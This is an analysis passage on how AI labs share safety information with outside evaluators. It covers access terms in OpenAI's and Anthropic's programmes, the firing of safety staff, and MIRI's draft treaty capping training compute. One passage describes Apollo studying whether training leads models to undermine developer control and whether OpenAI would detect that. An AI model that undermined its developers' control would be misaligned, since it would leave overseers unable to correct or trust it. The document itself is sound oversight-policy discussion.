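*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains Anthropic's arrangement in terms that fit selective disclosure well. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. So it shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. By 15 October it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

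OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. The two companies' programmes differ most in how freely evaluators can look around.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed questions |
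| Whom they can talk to | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories, including customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Can they tell the public about removals? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that SecureBio, a biosafety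 nonprofit, needs permission to publish, and that Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its work, also runs a joint business group with the company.

At OpenAI, Apollo will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would detect it. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits essential.

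The other three have narrower tasks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, all of which should make leaks less likely.

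Critics think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who she said help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

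OpenAI also fired three safety employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. The same confidentiality rules that protect a training method can make employees afraid to talk to an evaluator, whether or not the company intends this.

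This conflict is hard to avoid under Yudkowsky's adequate level, where a project withholds information from anyone who doesn't need it, because evaluators are most useful when they ask for something nobody thought they would need. A lab could instead let evaluators look widely inside the building and protect its methods by controlling what they take out and publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to this, though it is too new to judge.

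Outside evaluators need enough people and time, even when they have good access. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism comes from the investigators' own report. A company can also ignore what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions about development.

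### Closing the whole field

MIRI no longer expects one careful project to solve the problem. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, limits the size of training runs, and bans research that would hasten superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or make the limits harder to verify.

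The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. That limit would gradually stop working if research continued. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of the permitted size would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 operations today, which is 27 times the limit. The agreement therefore has to restrict algorithmic research as well as chips.

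Under the agreement, nobody would be allowed to look for the most dangerous insights, and closure would no longer serve to protect one careful team's lead. Governments would also need to inspect one another's data centres and question researchers, so a project that hid its work from inspectors would be suspected of cheating.

A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a data centre uses a lot of electricity, while a few people can develop an algorithm with a small computer and a whiteboard. MIRI would address this by combining legal prohibitions with several kinds of checks, and by relying on the chip limits to stop anyone from using a forbidden idea on a large scale. Inspectors would also have to decide which research is dangerous, and labs' trouble classifying safety papers suggests that inspectors would often disagree.

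People who fear concentrated power could object that the agreement would give a few governments control over a whole science. MIRI would reply that nobody would have a superintelligence to abuse, and that people could keep using today's AI. The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Kokotajlo agrees with MIRI that a serious slowdown needs international coordination, but in the meantime he wants the public to know what the most advanced systems can do.

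### Where the sides part

Much of the dispute depends on how long a project's lead lasts and how long its safety work takes. Secrecy can lengthen both. The invented figures below show why people who agree on the danger can still disagree about closure.

| Policy | Lead | Time needed for safety work | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1 month | 6 months | No |
| Disclose nothing | 9 months | 12 months | No |
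| Disclose only capabilities, safety cases and incidents | 8 months | 7 months | Yes |

If outsiders contributed nothing, safety work would take the same time under every policy, and disclosing nothing would be best. If no project could get more than three months ahead, all three policies would fail, and only an agreement among the competitors could provide enough time.

The evidence on leads currently favours MIRI's later view over Yudkowsky's earlier one. The top labs are too close together for any of them to stop for a year, though a lab that automated its research before the others might pull away. The extent to which secrecy slows safety work is far less certain. MIRI's secret programme got little outside criticism and failed, but it might have failed anyway, and embedded evaluators have only just started work. For now, the best policy for a single lab seems to be to withhold its methods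 but disclose safety cases and incidents, since this gives up little of any lead it has. The case for disclosing capabilities is harder to judge, because news of an ability proves to rivals that it is possible. A lab could delay this by telling regulators and evaluators first and the public some months later.

People also disagree about whom to trust with the secret. Yudkowsky would trust a team that met all his conditions, but he has never found one. Open-source advocates would rather trust the public than a few companies. Kokotajlo doesn't trust any small group, even a well-intentioned one, and MIRI would rely on governments that inspect one another. The labs have asked to be trusted, but Anthropic relaxed its early restraint about releasing frontier models, and OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman promised. Both are reasons to prefer rules that a company can't change by itself.
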